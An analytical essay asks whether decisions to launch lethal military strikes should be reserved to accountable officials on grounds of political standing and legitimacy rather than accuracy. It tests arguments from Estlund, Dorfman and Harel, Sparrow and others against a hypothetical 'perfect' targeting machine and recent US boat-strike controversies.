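# Political legitimacy and standing as reasons to reserve lethal decisions to accountable officials

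## What it means to reserve a strike to an official

Reserving a lethal decision means giving a named official or rank the power to approve an attack, and forbidding that person to delegate the decision to a subordinate or a machine. States already reserve some strikes for senior officials. In the United States, military commanders approve most targets, but certain strikes need approval from the secretary of defense or the president.

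Two kinds of argument support rules that reserve strikes to officials. An epistemic argument favours a decider who is more likely to be right. For example, a minister has more advisers than a captain and knows more about the diplomatic situation. An argument from standing favours a decider who is entitled to decide, regardless of competence. Its defenders hold that a killing by the state is legitimate only if someone entitled to decide it did so and must answer for it afterwards. The difference starts to matter in practice once software recommends targets, because if a machine judges better than the official, the epistemic argument no longer supports the rule, but the argument from standing still might.

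### How an attack gets approved

Engagement authority is the power, held at a set level of command or government, to approve an attack on a target. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), the targeting manual for US forces, describes who holds this authority and when it moves to another level. That edition was still current when the Project On Government Oversight, a Washington watchdog group, published *Questions Congress Should Ask About Caribbean Boat Strikes* after the US operation that removed Venezuela's leader.

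For a target that planners know about in advance, approval comes late in a long process. The joint force commander, who leads all the services in an operation, first issues objectives and guidance. Staff officers then study each proposed target, check it against the law of war and the rules of engagement, and estimate what each suitable weapon would do to the target and to the people around it. The commander approves the resulting list, rejects it or approves it with changes, and orders go out to the attacking units only after approval. The commander is therefore usually approving a prioritized list. Each target on it has a file containing the intelligence, the weapon options, the estimate of civilian harm and the odds of the weapon getting through, but the commander normally hears only a summary. On POGO's reading, the commander who validates a target bears the final responsibility for its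 legality, with military lawyers advising. The process also produces guidance, operation orders, target lists and no-strike lists, which POGO urged Congress to demand.

Commanders delegate the authority to strike further down the chain when time is short. For fleeting targets such as mobile missile launchers, the Joint Chiefs of Staff recommend giving it to the command post with the best picture of the situation and a direct line to the crews. Commanders can also give advance authorization, which approves a class of future strikes before anyone knows the particular target. *Machines Under Command*, an opinion piece in The American Mind, describes an example, the three settings that commanders already use for air defence. Under "weapons hold", a unit fires only in self-defence or on a specific order; under "weapons tight", only at targets it has positively identified as hostile; and under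 "weapons free", at anything it has not positively identified as friendly. The commander chooses the setting and, according to the piece, is responsible for the consequences, but does not approve each shot.

The US manual calls a target "sensitive" when the president or the secretary of defense must review and approve the planned attack. The commanders of the large regional commands normally write the criteria into plans and rules of engagement. The usual grounds are a high probability of harm to civilians, political or diplomatic damage (from an attack near a neighbouring state's territory, for example), environmental hazard and bad public reaction. Under the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015), the president or the secretary sets, for each operation, who may decide and how many expected civilian deaths make higher approval necessary.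 A target is automatically sensitive if the estimate exceeds that number or if planners cannot keep the weapon's effects from crossing a border.

Parts of the 2015 text are out of date. Defense Daily reported that the Pentagon dropped the numerical cutoff from its doctrine in 2018 and that commands now work from a classified successor to the instruction. Sarah Holewinski, the director of Human Rights Watch's Washington office, defended the cutoff, saying it forces officials to discuss how many civilian deaths they will accept. But the cutoff was never the sole basis for a decision about a strike. The 2018 manual forbids commanders to authorize a strike, or refer it upward, "solely through a mechanistic or numeric process". That phrase refers to casualty calculations, and reading it as a rule about artificial intelligence would be a stretch.

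None of this doctrine contains an argument from standing. The manual's stated reason for caution with sensitive targets is that attacking them improperly could have unintended effects. That reason concerns consequences, so a sufficiently good forecaster would satisfy it. Officials tend to mix the two kinds of reason. In September 2025 US forces began attacking boats near Venezuela that they suspected of carrying drugs, and Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, kept the decision on the first strikes for himself. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) quoted him giving two different reasons within two sentences. He said that "you want to own that responsibility", and that he would make the call himself to "make sure it's the right strike".

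On 2 September a second strike killed survivors of the first. The White House said that Hegseth had authorized Admiral Frank Bradley to conduct the strikes and that Bradley had directed the engagement, according to Axios' *White House defends Hegseth and second strike on boat near Venezuela* (2025). Hegseth said he had watched the first strike live and had left for another meeting before the second. *From Denial to Defiance* (2025) reported the administration's position that Bradley approved the second strike under authority Hegseth had delegated for the campaign. Legal experts disputed whether anyone could lawfully have ordered it, but much of the argument was about whose decision it had been. Knowing who decided is useful even to someone who cares only about accuracy, since it shows whom to retrain or replace, but the public and Congress may have wanted to know for other reasons too.

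### The militia leader

A simpler case leaves out the disagreement about whether the strike was right. A militia has been shelling border towns from inside a neighbouring state. Its leader is spending one night in a house there, and analysts expect an attack to kill four civilians as well. Three deciders receive the same file: a captain on duty in the operations centre, the defence minister, and a machine built to judge such cases. All three conclude that the strike should go ahead, and in this case they are correct, because the threat to the towns is grave enough to justify the four civilian deaths.

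Under rules like the American ones, the captain would have no authority to approve this attack. A strike on a neighbour's soil carries diplomatic risk, which is enough to make the target sensitive. The four expected deaths might also make it sensitive, depending on the cutoff. With a cutoff of five they would not, but the file would still go to the minister because of the diplomatic risk. The question is what difference, if any, it makes which of the three decides.

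On one view, if a minister, a captain and a machine would all order the same strike, it makes no difference which of them does. The same five people die in the same way, for the same reasons, and the families of the four civilians have no evident reason to prefer a minister's order to a captain's. The rule reserving the strike to an official is then a precaution for cases where the three would disagree, and if the machine has the best record in those cases, the rule leads to more deaths.

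The opposite answer is that a captain who launches the attack, acting on a correct private judgment, still does wrong because the decision to attack inside another country belonged to someone else. Most people, including most soldiers, would probably say that the captain should be disciplined even if everyone agrees that the strike was right. If so, something besides the quality of the judgment matters.

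What the captain lacked is not yet a reason to exclude the machine, though. The minister could have delegated the decision to the captain beforehand, as the White House said Hegseth had done with Bradley, and the captain's order would then have been proper. If the captain lacked only a delegation, perhaps the machine does too. The case therefore raises a question about rank (why the minister rather than the captain?) and a question about kind (why an official at all?). Existing doctrine deals mostly with rank, and an argument for excluding machines cannot rely on those rules to answer the question about kind.

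### Being right and being entitled

Suppose a law professor who knows more about sentencing than any judge in the district reads a convicted burglar's file and correctly concludes that the right sentence is three years. The professor has not sentenced the burglar, and a prison governor who locked the burglar up on the professor's word would be committing false imprisonment, even though three years is the right sentence. The next morning a less learned judge, in a hurry, gives the burglar five years. That is too long, but the burglar must serve it unless a higher court changes it.

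The professor has competence, which is reliability in reaching the right decision. The judge has standing, which is a person's or body's entitlement to make a decision, apart from how well they would make it. A decision has legitimacy when someone entitled to make it made it in the proper way. The judge's five-year sentence is legitimate but lacks justification, because the facts of the burglary do not support five years. The professor's figure of three years is justified but has no legal force. The judge is also answerable, which means being open to a demand, from someone entitled to make it, to explain and justify a decision and to bear the consequences. The burglar can appeal, the higher court can demand reasons, and a judge who took a bribe can lose office and go to prison. The professor may have to defend the three-year figure at a seminar, but has made no binding decision that anyone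 could reverse.

In the operations centre example, the captain, the minister and the machine are equally competent on this occasion, and the strike is justified whoever orders it. Only the minister has standing, and if the minister follows the proper procedure, the strike is also legitimate. The minister could also misread the file and order a strike that is legitimate but unjustified. That possibility reasonably makes many people uneasy about treating standing as a reason to reserve the decision to an official. Legitimacy does not protect the four civilians, and at most it settles whose mistake their deaths were and who may demand an explanation.

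A 2026 article in The Cove, the Australian Army's forum for professional discussion, imagines a commander who has ninety seconds to approve a strike that an ally's AI system has recommended with a confidence of 0.94. The commander has never met the analysts behind the recommendation and, before approving it, asks a legal officer whether they are working to the ally's standard or to Australia's. The question is partly about accuracy, since one standard may require better verification than the other, and partly about authority. According to the article, the legitimacy of every Australian strike comes from the Australian people, and the commander answers to them and to Australian law, whatever an ally's rules permit. The strike goes well, but six months later the commander is still troubled about the frame in which they made the decision. The article asserts this view of legitimacy without arguing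 for it, but it clearly states what anyone arguing from standing has to defend.

The comparison with sentencing fails in one respect. A burglar has had a trial and lives under the legal system that gives the judge authority, while the militia leader and the four civilians are in another country and have had neither a hearing nor a vote. The minister's standing comes from the minister's own public, and it is far from obvious why it should mean anything to the people the strike would hit.

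### The argument in premises

With the terms separated, the argument from standing runs as follows:

1. A killing by the state needs someone entitled to decide it, and being right about the killing does not make anyone entitled.
2. The entitlement comes from the public in whose name the state kills, and it reaches a decider through an office: by election, by appointment or by a place in the chain of command.
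3. Nobody can hold the entitlement without being answerable for the death.
4. A machine can neither hold such an office nor answer for a death, so nobody can give it the entitlement.
5. For some strikes, the entitled person must decide on the particular killing. Approving a class of strikes in advance is not enough.
6. A signature counts as that person's decision only if the person really made one.
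7. So some strikes may not be left to a machine, however accurate.

Premise 1 has to come first because the rest of the argument depends on it. One can test it by imagining a machine that never errs about a strike and asking which objections to using the machine remain. If none do, the supposed argument from standing is really an epistemic argument.

Premise 2 contains a claim about democracy and a claim about war. The claim about democracy is that an official can decide in the public's name, while an expert or a device the public happens to trust cannot. Testing this claim means asking where the official's power comes from and whether it extends to foreigners. The claim about war draws on an old requirement that only a proper authority may wage war, and on the rule of responsible command, under which fighters must serve under a person responsible for their conduct. When applied to single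 strikes, the requirement and the rule may both give the premise less support than it needs.

Premise 3 depends on what it takes to answer for a death, and on whether an official who relied on a machine could do so just as well. A defender of Premise 4 must explain why a statute could not give legal powers to a targeting system, a question the captain's case left open. Offices are human inventions, and legislatures have given such powers to companies and other things that are not people.

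Premise 5 matters more than it appears to, because someone could accept the first four premises and still let the machine fire on the militia leader, provided that the minister had earlier approved all strikes meeting certain conditions. The machine would then be carrying out the minister's decision, much as an air-defence battery does under "weapons free". Ruling this out requires saying which strikes need a fresh decision and at what level, which is also what the drafter of a rule most needs to know. Premise 6 guards against an easier evasion, in which the minister approves whatever the machine recommends without reading it. The machine has then made the decision, even though the strike has an official's name on it. A rule-maker therefore needs some way to tell a real decision from an empty approval, preferably before the strike and at least after it.

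## Separating standing from accuracy: the test of the perfect machine

The test of the perfect machine is to state an argument for a human decider as its defenders would, and then suppose a machine that always makes the correct decision about a strike, including when to hold fire. If the argument no longer gives any reason to prefer the human, it was epistemic, meaning that it depended on who is more likely to decide correctly, even if it was made in moral terms.

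An objection that still applies to a perfect machine needs another check, because it may have nothing to do with standing. The check is to replace the machine with the captain from the operations centre, a human with sound judgment but no authority over the strike. If that resolves the objection, it was an objection to machines, and it does not show that the decision belongs to a minister.

"Correct" here has to mean correct about whom to attack and when, leaving open who should decide. Otherwise, someone who argues that officials should decide could win by definition, by calling a strike incorrect whenever no official decided on it.

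### Arguments that depend on error

Most of the common objections to letting machines make lethal decisions are predictions that the machine will make mistakes. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) recalls leading Rangers through a long firefight in Afghanistan in 2009. Radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team all supported the same conclusion. He authorized his men to fire, but they hit the wrong location, and the error left two Rangers wounded. He grants that software comparing the sensor feeds might have changed the outcome, but he wants a human to keep the decision in close ground combat because a machine computes and does not judge. A child crouching by the road could be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb. If a machine could tell these apart every time, Ramos's main argument would no longer apply. His remaining point, which he mentions almost in passing,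 is that he told his commander at once that the decision and the responsibility were his.

A perfect machine would also meet the objection that machines miss context. Sparrow (2016) points out in *Robots and respect* that a man with a rifle may not be a fighter, since in many places men carry weapons as a matter of honour, and that a tank may be decommissioned and have children climbing on it. He presents these as obstacles to programming, which a perfect machine has by definition overcome. The roboticist Ronald Arkin, whose case for autonomous weapons Sparrow examines, expects machines eventually to outperform soldiers, with better sensors and no fear or anger. Heller (2023) lists cognitive biases, physical limits and negative emotions among the shortcomings of human decision-makers. The epistemic argument might therefore come to favour machines well before anyone builds a perfect one. Sparrow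 replies to Arkin that outperforming soldiers settles the matter only for people who judge a weapon by its consequences. That seems fair, but anyone who rejects the machine on this ground needs a reason other than accuracy.

Proportionality is a harder case. The law of war forbids an attack whose expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage. Sparrow lists what a decider has to know to apply this rule: how much the attack would achieve, what other means could achieve it, what would follow from waiting, whether another chance would come, and which weapons are available. Almost everything on the list is a fact or a forecast, so the objection that machines get these wrong fails the test like the others. But it is not obvious that there is a single correct answer to whether the expected harm is "excessive", and better forecasting would not supply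 one.

The objection that machines lack moral understanding has two meanings, which its defenders do not always distinguish. It could mean that a machine that doesn't grasp why killing is grave will eventually kill the wrong person. This is a prediction of error, so it does not apply to a perfect machine. The objection could also mean that killing without understanding wrongs the victim even when the target is correctly chosen. The international lawyers Shany and Shereshevsky (2025) discuss this second version in *Programmed to Obey*. They attribute it to other scholars, who argue that a machine cannot value the life it takes, and cite Heller's reading that only a moral agent may decide to kill. This version applies even to a perfect machine. But the captain is also a moral agent, so it does not show that the decision should be reserved to the minister.

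*Should We Stop Killer Robots?* (2015) relays a complaint by the philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser that objections to autonomous weapons tend to be contingent, meaning that they rest on shortcomings machines might lose. A contingent objection can still be a very good one. A rule that keeps machines out because they misidentify people is sensible for as long as they do. What the test changes is how to write the rule. If accuracy is the reason, the rule should specify the evidence that would end it and a date for looking at that evidence. A drafter who would refuse to include such a clause, whatever the evidence, probably has some other reason in mind. (The worry about a "responsibility gap", that nobody could answer for a machine's mistake, has no occasion if there are no mistakes, though someone may still have to answer for a correct killing.)

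### Reasons and respect

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser offer their own argument, which they think is not contingent. They argue that even if machines came to make moral decisions as well as people do, deploying them would be wrong, because machines cannot act for the right reasons in matters of life and death. *Autonomous weapon systems and acting for the right reasons* rejects this view. Still, the argument has some appeal. If a soldier shot a lawful target out of hatred for the target's people, most of us would find something wrong in it, even though the soldier hit the right person.

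The example also shows the argument's weakness, because a machine that does not act for the right reasons does not act out of hatred either. *Should autonomous weapons need a reason to kill?* (2022) argues that a weapon incapable of acting for a wrong reason is morally preferable to soldiers who will probably, but not certainly, act for the right one. If so, soldiers' reasons justify preferring them only when the soldiers are idealized. Right reasons can still matter on this view, but the choice then depends on how often real soldiers have them.

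Even if the argument from right reasons succeeds, it is of little use to someone who wants to reserve strikes to ministers. A minister with the standing to approve the attack on the militia leader might do so because an election is ten days away and a strike would look strong. Anyone who cared only about reasons would have to prefer the captain, who lacks that standing but would launch the attack to protect the towns.

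The argument from disrespect is similar. Building on an essay by the philosopher Thomas Nagel, Sparrow argues that killing by autonomous weapon fails to respect the humanity of the enemy. He concedes that the argument is strongest only if the robot itself does the killing. If the robot is just a tool that the people who sent it use to kill, whether its use is disrespectful depends largely on convention, on what people take such treatment to express. *Robots and Respect* (2016), a reply in the same journal, calls Sparrow's distinction between autonomous and accepted weapons "illusory". *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants* (2020) instead traces the disrespect to the breach of a "martial contract" between combatants.

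*Respect for Persons and the Ethics of Autonomous Weapons*, published in The Strategy Bridge, quotes a blunter objection from Paul Scharre, that war has no tradition of giving enemies a dignified death. The article replies that the horror of the death does not matter, and that respect is something moral agents owe one another. If so, whoever orders the attack owes the target that respect. But the militia leader is asleep when the missile hits, and it is hard to see how a staff officer's analysis respects him if a machine's would not. There may be an answer, but it would not depend on the officer's rank, since an unauthorized captain could respect the sleeping man as well as a minister could.

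### Why being right does not make anyone the boss

Anyone who argues from standing has to explain why a decider who is right might still not be entitled to decide. The best-known explanation concerns democracy rather than war. In *Democratic Authority*, Estlund (2007) grants that some political decisions are better than others and that some people know better than others which decisions those are, but he denies that anything follows about who should rule. "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" he asks, and he calls the inference from expertise to authority the expert/boss fallacy. A surgeon knows more about the operation than the patient does, but the surgeon's right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent. Most citizens have never consented to their government, so its authority needs some other basis, and expertise alone does not provide one.

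Estlund's missing premise is that a justification for political authority must be acceptable to all qualified points of view. Crazy or vicious views don't count as qualified, so a man who thinks his race should rule the others cannot veto a constitution. But a qualified view may still be false. Estlund suggests that even if the pope had direct knowledge of God's will, it would not follow that a state could coerce atheists on the basis of Catholic doctrine. The same holds for claims to expertise. Lister (2010) explains in *Liberal Foundations of Democratic Authority* that, on Estlund's view, it is not unreasonable for an ordinary person to doubt that the supposed experts know more or mean well, or to suspect that whatever made them experts also biased them.

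Estlund defines authority as the moral power to require or forbid actions through commands. A state has legitimacy, in his sense, when it may permissibly issue and enforce its commands because of the process that produced them. In the strike, the state commands the crew to launch, but it does not command the militia leader to do anything. Citizens must live with any retaliation. The argument therefore bears most directly on whether a machine's verdict could oblige the crew to fire and the public to put up with the result, and it was not designed to show what the state owes the people in the house.

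Estlund also thinks accuracy matters. If fairness were all that mattered, he says, a country could settle its laws by flipping coins, since everyone would have the same chance of influencing the outcome, namely zero, but nobody would accept that. He compares democratic procedures to a jury trial. A jury's verdict, like the judge's five-year sentence for the burglar, binds within limits even when it is wrong, but it binds partly because trials have some tendency to get things right. Democratic procedures have authority in a similar way, because they do better than chance and no better procedure is acceptable to every qualified point of view. On this account, standing requires a modestly competent procedure, but not one that is right every time. A defence ministry whose approvals were no more accurate than coin flips would lose its claim to standing, even if it had statutory authority.

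In Cato Unbound's *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (2006), the economist Bryan Caplan objected that "because I know best", if true, is a more satisfactory reply than "because there are more of us", and that Estlund's requirement comes close to assuming democracy in order to defend it. People in a shelled border town would probably see his point. In *Reply to Copp, Gaus, Richardson, and Edmundson* (2011), Estlund concedes that he has offered little positive argument for the requirement. He treats it as provisional, defended against the main objections and worth adopting to see what theory results.

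On Estlund's account, the requirement applies to itself, so all qualified views must accept the same standard for who is qualified. Lister doubts that views near the edge of the qualified range would agree on where that edge lies. He adds that any demand for unanimity needs a default for when unanimity fails. Both problems are acute for strikes. A pacifist who objects to every procedure for approving killings would, if qualified, block the minister as well as the machine, and excluding the pacifist needs a justification. If the default is that nobody fires, the requirement would protect the militia leader and leave the towns under shelling, so a defender of ministers has to show why the minister should decide by default.

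### Three suppositions about perfection

The scope of Estlund's argument depends on what people know about the machine and whether they agree on what would make a machine perfect.

Suppose the machine is perfect but nobody can know it. The minister then cannot distinguish it from any other promising system. Even a clean record would be limited evidence, because a machine with an error rate of one per cent would still get through 300 independent strikes without a mistake about one time in twenty. Reviewers would also have to recognize any mistakes, which is difficult after a missile has destroyed the evidence. The arguments from error therefore return as arguments about proof. A separate argument applies if the minister has seen conclusive tests that are all secret. The minister then has no epistemic reason to distrust the machine, but the public does. In Cato Unbound's *Expert/Boss Fallacy*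 (2006), Estlund maintains that it is enough that some reasonable citizens could have doubts about the experts, whether or not he shares them. If he is right, the minister's private certainty cannot give the machine authority over everyone else.

Suppose everyone knows the machine is perfect. Arguments from error no longer apply, and Estlund's argument is weakened too, because he objected to expert rule on the grounds that reasonable people could doubt the experts. In his 2011 reply, he holds that any possible reasonable objection defeats a justification, even one that everyone accepts today, since people must have room to change their minds. The machine's perfection would therefore have to be as certain as arithmetic. If it were, his requirement would no longer rule out the machine, though meeting it may not be enough to give the machine authority. Someone who still wants an official to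 decide would need another ground, for instance that a public should make its own decisions about killing even when it could get better ones elsewhere.

The intuition that the captain deserves discipline for a correct but unauthorized attack gives less support than it seems to for the view that standing matters apart from accuracy. Armies punish captains who act on their private judgment partly because the next captain's judgment will be worse, and this concern may still influence people's reactions even when they are told to assume that the captain was right. Without that worry, some would still say that the attack was not the captain's to order, but I suspect others would stop caring. A machine known to be perfect is the hardest case for a defender of standing, and the case where requiring an official to merely repeat the machine's verdict looks most like ceremony.

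The last supposition is that reasonable people disagree about what "perfect" means, and proportionality is the clearest example. Make the militia-leader case closer than it was, so that the justice of the strike is no longer given, and assume for simplicity that the whole military advantage is a number of lives saved in the border towns. Call that number A, and the expected number of civilians killed C. A decider strikes when

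A > w × C,

where w is the number of townspeople who must be saved for each civilian killed. The machine forecasts perfectly that the strike will save ten townspeople and kill four civilians. With w at 2 the threshold is eight, and the strike goes ahead. With w at 3 the threshold is twelve, and the machine holds fire. The forecast is the same both times, and more sensors would not help to choose between them.

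If reasonable people defend every value of w from 2 to 3, a strike that saves more than twelve townspeople still passes on all their views, and one that saves fewer than eight fails on all of them. Between eight and twelve, there may be no correct answer for the machine to find. Similarly, Peter argues in *Political Authority and Expertise* that political decisions often depend on complex issues for which sufficiently robust expertise is not available. Someone must still choose a value, because doing nothing also decides the matter, and the towns suffer for it. When there is no correct answer, a claim to know best cannot establish who is entitled to choose.

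A believer in moral truth may object that there is one correct value of w, the exchange rate between townspeople and foreign civilians, and that the machine knows it. Estlund's argument would still raise the problem of standing, because the machine would be in the pope's position, right about something that reasonable people are free to doubt.

Disagreement about proportionality is a reason for an entitled person to choose the weight w, but it does not by itself justify requiring a minister to approve each attack, as a defender of reserved decisions may want. A cabinet or a legislature could fix w for a whole campaign and let the machine apply it to each strike, as a commander does in choosing a setting for air defence. To justify a minister's approval of each attack, one would also have to show that no weight chosen beforehand fits the cases well enough. That may be true of strikes with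 serious diplomatic consequences, but it is much less plausible for a battery shooting down drones.

### Permission to strike

*Programmed to Obey* seems to make an argument that would hold even if the machine were perfect. Shany and Shereshevsky accept for the sake of argument that autonomous weapons may follow the law of war better than soldiers do, but they still oppose them. The law permits attacks on legitimate targets but never requires them, so a soldier, or someone else in the chain of command, can always decline. Their central example comes from George Orwell's memoir of the Spanish Civil War, by way of the philosopher Michael Walzer. Orwell had a clear view of an enemy soldier running along a trench and was entitled to shoot him, but did not, partly because the man was holding up his trousers with both hands. Shany and Shereshevsky argue that autonomous weapons could turn a war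 in which soldiers use force selectively into one in which every lawful target comes under attack.

So far the complaint is that machines would kill too many people, and the test answers it. A perfect machine would spare the man with the trousers if it was right to spare him. Even an ordinary machine need not kill everyone the law allows it to kill, since commanders can give it narrower rules. Shany and Shereshevsky acknowledge that their argument would lose strength if designers built a weapon that complied with the law and also showed restraint where the law did not demand it, though they see few signs that states plan to build one.

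Shany and Shereshevsky think their argument would keep some force even against a machine programmed to show restraint, because that restraint would still follow a script. They value "the mere ability to choose", whether the choice is made from pity or sheer whim. In their view, this ability allows soldiers to be more than instruments of war and lets the people they target hope that somebody will relent. This part of the argument applies even to a perfect machine, but one may doubt how much weight it deserves. A capricious soldier can only save lives compared with a machine that fires at everyone the law allows, but will sometimes shoot a man whom a machine that fires only when it should would have spared. That man might have preferred to give up the hope of mercy and face the machine. Shany and Shereshevsky accept that a large enough reduction in suffering could override their argument.

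However much this ability to choose matters, it is not standing, because any human in a position to fire has it, including the unauthorized captain. Shany and Shereshevsky also accept software that recommends targets, even if operators usually defer to it, because an operator keeps the formal power to refuse. They want someone to make the choice but say little about who it should be.

The gap between permitted and required strikes supports an argument from standing, but a different one from theirs. Suppose the law allows the strike on the militia leader and the moral reasons are evenly balanced. Attacking tonight and waiting a week while a mediator seeks a ceasefire would both be defensible. A perfect machine could identify both options as acceptable, but its accuracy would give it no basis for choosing between them. It could pick one at random, but someone would first have to decide that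 a random choice was good enough. Because the choice puts either the townspeople or the people in the house at risk and commits the state to a policy, we want to know whose decision it is.

That applies to mercy as well. Orwell gave up one shot, at no great cost to anyone else. A captain who receives a lawful order to strike the militia leader and lets him go out of pity gives up some of the safety of the towns, which was not the captain's to give. Here the argument from standing and *Programmed to Obey* part company, since Shany and Shereshevsky find something valuable in a refusal at any level, and a defender of standing has to ask whether the person refusing was entitled to refuse. (A soldier who refuses an unlawful order is in a different position, because nobody was entitled to give it.)

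Lieblich (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Obligation to Exercise Discretion*, comes nearer to a claim about entitlement. In a presentation at the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, he argued by analogy with administrative law that an official who has discretion over individuals must actually exercise it. A programmed weapon binds that discretion in advance, he argued, which makes the use of power arbitrary. But he limits the claim to machines incapable of human-like metacognition, roughly the ability to reflect on and revise one's own thinking. The objection as stated would not apply to a machine with that ability. Extending it to such a machine would require holding that the discretion belongs to the official personally, and that someone else's use of it, however good, does not count.

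The table uses the original militia leader case, in which the threat is grave enough to justify four civilian deaths, and varies competence and standing separately. The perfect machine appears beside the captain on the assumption that nobody has given it the power to decide.

| Decider | Competent? | Standing? | What happens | The resulting strike |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A minister with good judgment | Yes | Yes | Follows the procedure, reads the file correctly and orders the attack | Justified and legitimate |
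| A minister with poor judgment | No | Yes | Follows the procedure but trusts a bad informant; the leader left that afternoon, and only the four civilians die | Legitimate but unjustified; the minister must answer for it |
| A captain with good judgment, or a perfect machine, without delegated authority | Yes | No | Reads the file correctly and launches the attack | Justified but not legitimate |
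| A captain with poor judgment and no delegated authority | No | No | Trusts the same informant and launches without asking anyone | Neither justified nor legitimate |

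## Deciding in the public's name

If being right doesn't give anyone the authority to decide, a defender of standing has to say what does. The state's rules let the minister in the militia-leader case approve the strike, but a legislature could have given that power to someone else, and the rules alone don't explain why it should matter morally that an official decided. Two Israeli legal scholars, Avihay Dorfman and Alon Harel, have tried to explain this. They developed their view in arguments about private prisons and mercenaries, and later applied it to algorithms.

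In *Law as Standing*, Dorfman and Harel (2024) ask what a statute against stealing adds if stealing was already wrong. They answer that law's distinctive moral virtue is legitimacy, not justice. A philosopher could tell people what justice requires, but law lets them treat a decision as made by all of them and by no one of them in particular. Public officials make this possible because their value lies in acting in the citizens' name.

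### Acting for people and acting in their name

Volokh (2026), in *What's (Fundamentally) Wrong with Privatization?*, sets out the steps of the argument in Dorfman and Harel's book, *Reclaiming the Public*, before arguing against most of them. Dorfman and Harel assume that private persons are free and equal, so none of them has standing to dictate rules to the others. A state does dictate rules to everyone, and on their view it can do so legitimately only if it acts in the citizens' name. This is different from acting for them, which is what a guardian does for a child. A government that treated adults this way would stand above them, and Dorfman and Harel call that tyrannical even if the rules are good.

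To act in people's name, a representative must defer to their point of view. This requires being willing to follow the citizens' judgments instead of one's own, and having a procedure for finding out what those judgments are. Elections may be such a procedure, though Dorfman and Harel do not think that representation always requires democracy. If the representative defers closely enough, the decision is attributable to the citizens. They then ought to take some responsibility for it and cannot stay indifferent to it, though it does not follow that anyone may blame or prosecute them for it.

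An official with a hard case cannot consult the whole public, so the account has to leave room for discretion. The public has no existing opinion on most cases, so the official needs more than good will. Dorfman and Harel therefore require a community of practice, a body of officials who work out together what the public interest demands. Politicians must be able to guide this practice, change its norms and intervene in it. Someone outside the practice may do the same job competently, but will be following a private judgment, and the act will be that person's own.

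Dorfman and Harel argue in *The Case Against Privatization* that only a state can do some things, because their value depends on who does them. Punishment is one, since it expresses a community's condemnation. A neighbour who locked a burglar in a cellar for three years would not have punished him in this sense, even if the term were just. War is another, at least when a state fights for a legitimate interest of its own, such as self-defence, and every action in such a war must be attributable to the sovereign. Dorfman and Harel apply this to mercenaries. A private person can do exactly what the state ordered, but this does not count as executing the order, and the act is not the state's. The violence then fails to realize the end that was supposed to justify it, which in war is fighting for the polity's public good.

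Volokh doubts that anyone can decide in another person's name in this sense. Suppose a friend buys you a present after a long talk about your tastes, sincerely trying to choose as you would. The friend still chose it, and unless it is exactly what you would have picked, the choice is not yours. A public is much harder to represent than one person, because its members disagree. Dorfman and Harel respond that an authority need only be representative enough overall, and that people who disagree about a decision may still share a view about how to make it.

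This concession means that a citizen who opposes every attack on foreign soil is an author of the attack on the militia leader only by sharing in the procedure behind it. That is a fairly weak kind of authorship, and it may not be worth keeping if that requires a less accurate decider.

### A prison run for profit

In 2009 the Israeli Supreme Court considered a similar idea when it struck down a statute that would have privatized a prison (HCJ 2605/05). As Volokh describes the judgment, the court thought it critical whether the body that imprisons people is motivated mainly by the public interest or by a private one. It held that a company's economic motives were enough to violate the prisoners' human rights, even if the company treated them exactly as the state's own prisons would. The Israel Prison Service, by contrast, takes its orders from the executive and acts on behalf of the public.

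The judges supposed that private prisons would treat inmates the same as public ones, and still found something wrong with them. The test of the perfect machine does roughly the same for strikes by setting aside all worries about worse results. Volokh objects that the judges relied on the supposed essence of each sector. A public prison guard may care only about the pay, and the private company may be run by retired prison officials who want to do the job well. If the court's contrast was a claim about how people behave, it needed evidence, and if it was not, Volokh sees no reason to accept it.

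The ruling is of limited use as an argument against machines. A targeting system has no shareholders, though its manufacturer does, and it is hard to think of anything more subordinate to the executive than software that a ministry owns and can switch off. An objection based on private motive therefore applies less to the machine than to the company, and arguably less than to some ministers. Excluding the machine requires Dorfman and Harel's own reason, that the act must come out of a practice of deference.

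Volokh finds a gap in Dorfman and Harel's argument that matters more for machines than for prisons. Dorfman and Harel accept that some public bodies, such as an independent commission that draws election districts, should be free of political control, which seems to break their rule that politicians must be able to intervene. They reply that a contractor has a right to be left alone within the terms of its contract, while a commission has only a mandate, which the public may revoke when it no longer serves the general interest. Volokh answers that a government can write a contract it may cancel at will, but needs a new statute to free itself from a commission.

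By the test of rights, though, a machine looks more like the commission than the contractor, since nobody thinks a targeting system has a claim against the defence ministry to finish its work undisturbed. It does seem to lack membership of a community of practice, but Dorfman and Harel do not treat even that as closed to outsiders in principle. They allow that a private firm's employees could count as public officials if they met both conditions, though they call the case "fantastic".

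John Gardner, a legal philosopher at Oxford, thought it futile to look for such a conceptual barrier. In remarks that Bill Edmundson discusses on Jotwell, a site where legal scholars review recent work, Gardner points out that a company might deliver each service better than the state does, yet the steady transfer of services could still make the political system worse. Chiara Cordelli, a political philosopher whose book Volokh reviews alongside theirs, describes one way this happens. Officials who stop performing a task lose the ability to perform it, then the ability to supervise those who do, and then have to hire others to supervise.

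The same could happen with strikes. A ministry that had left its targeting to a machine for twenty years might have nobody left who knew how to question a target or when to end a campaign. Assuming a perfect machine doesn't answer this prediction about consequences, because the machine is perfect only at choosing whom to attack and when. But the prediction concerns strikes as a whole, so it could justify having people make some of the decisions for practice without showing that they must make the one about the militia leader.

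### Algorithms and authorship

Public bodies already use algorithms in decisions about parole, punishment and welfare payments. In *Why Not Artificial Intelligence?*, Dorfman and Harel (2024) argue that decisions made by AI algorithms are not made in the public's name. Harel has also defended this claim with another co-author. The value of some decisions depends on who makes them and how, as well as on whether they are good. Wide use of AI in public institutions distances citizens from decisions that ought to be their own.

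If deference means finding out what citizens judge and acting on it, a machine with enough data could represent them more faithfully than a minister who relies on a few newspapers and conversations with donors. In Isaac Asimov's short story "Franchise", a computer questions a single voter, combines the answers with its other data, and works out how the election would have gone, so nobody needs to hold one. Even if the result is always right, most readers feel that the citizens have not elected anybody.

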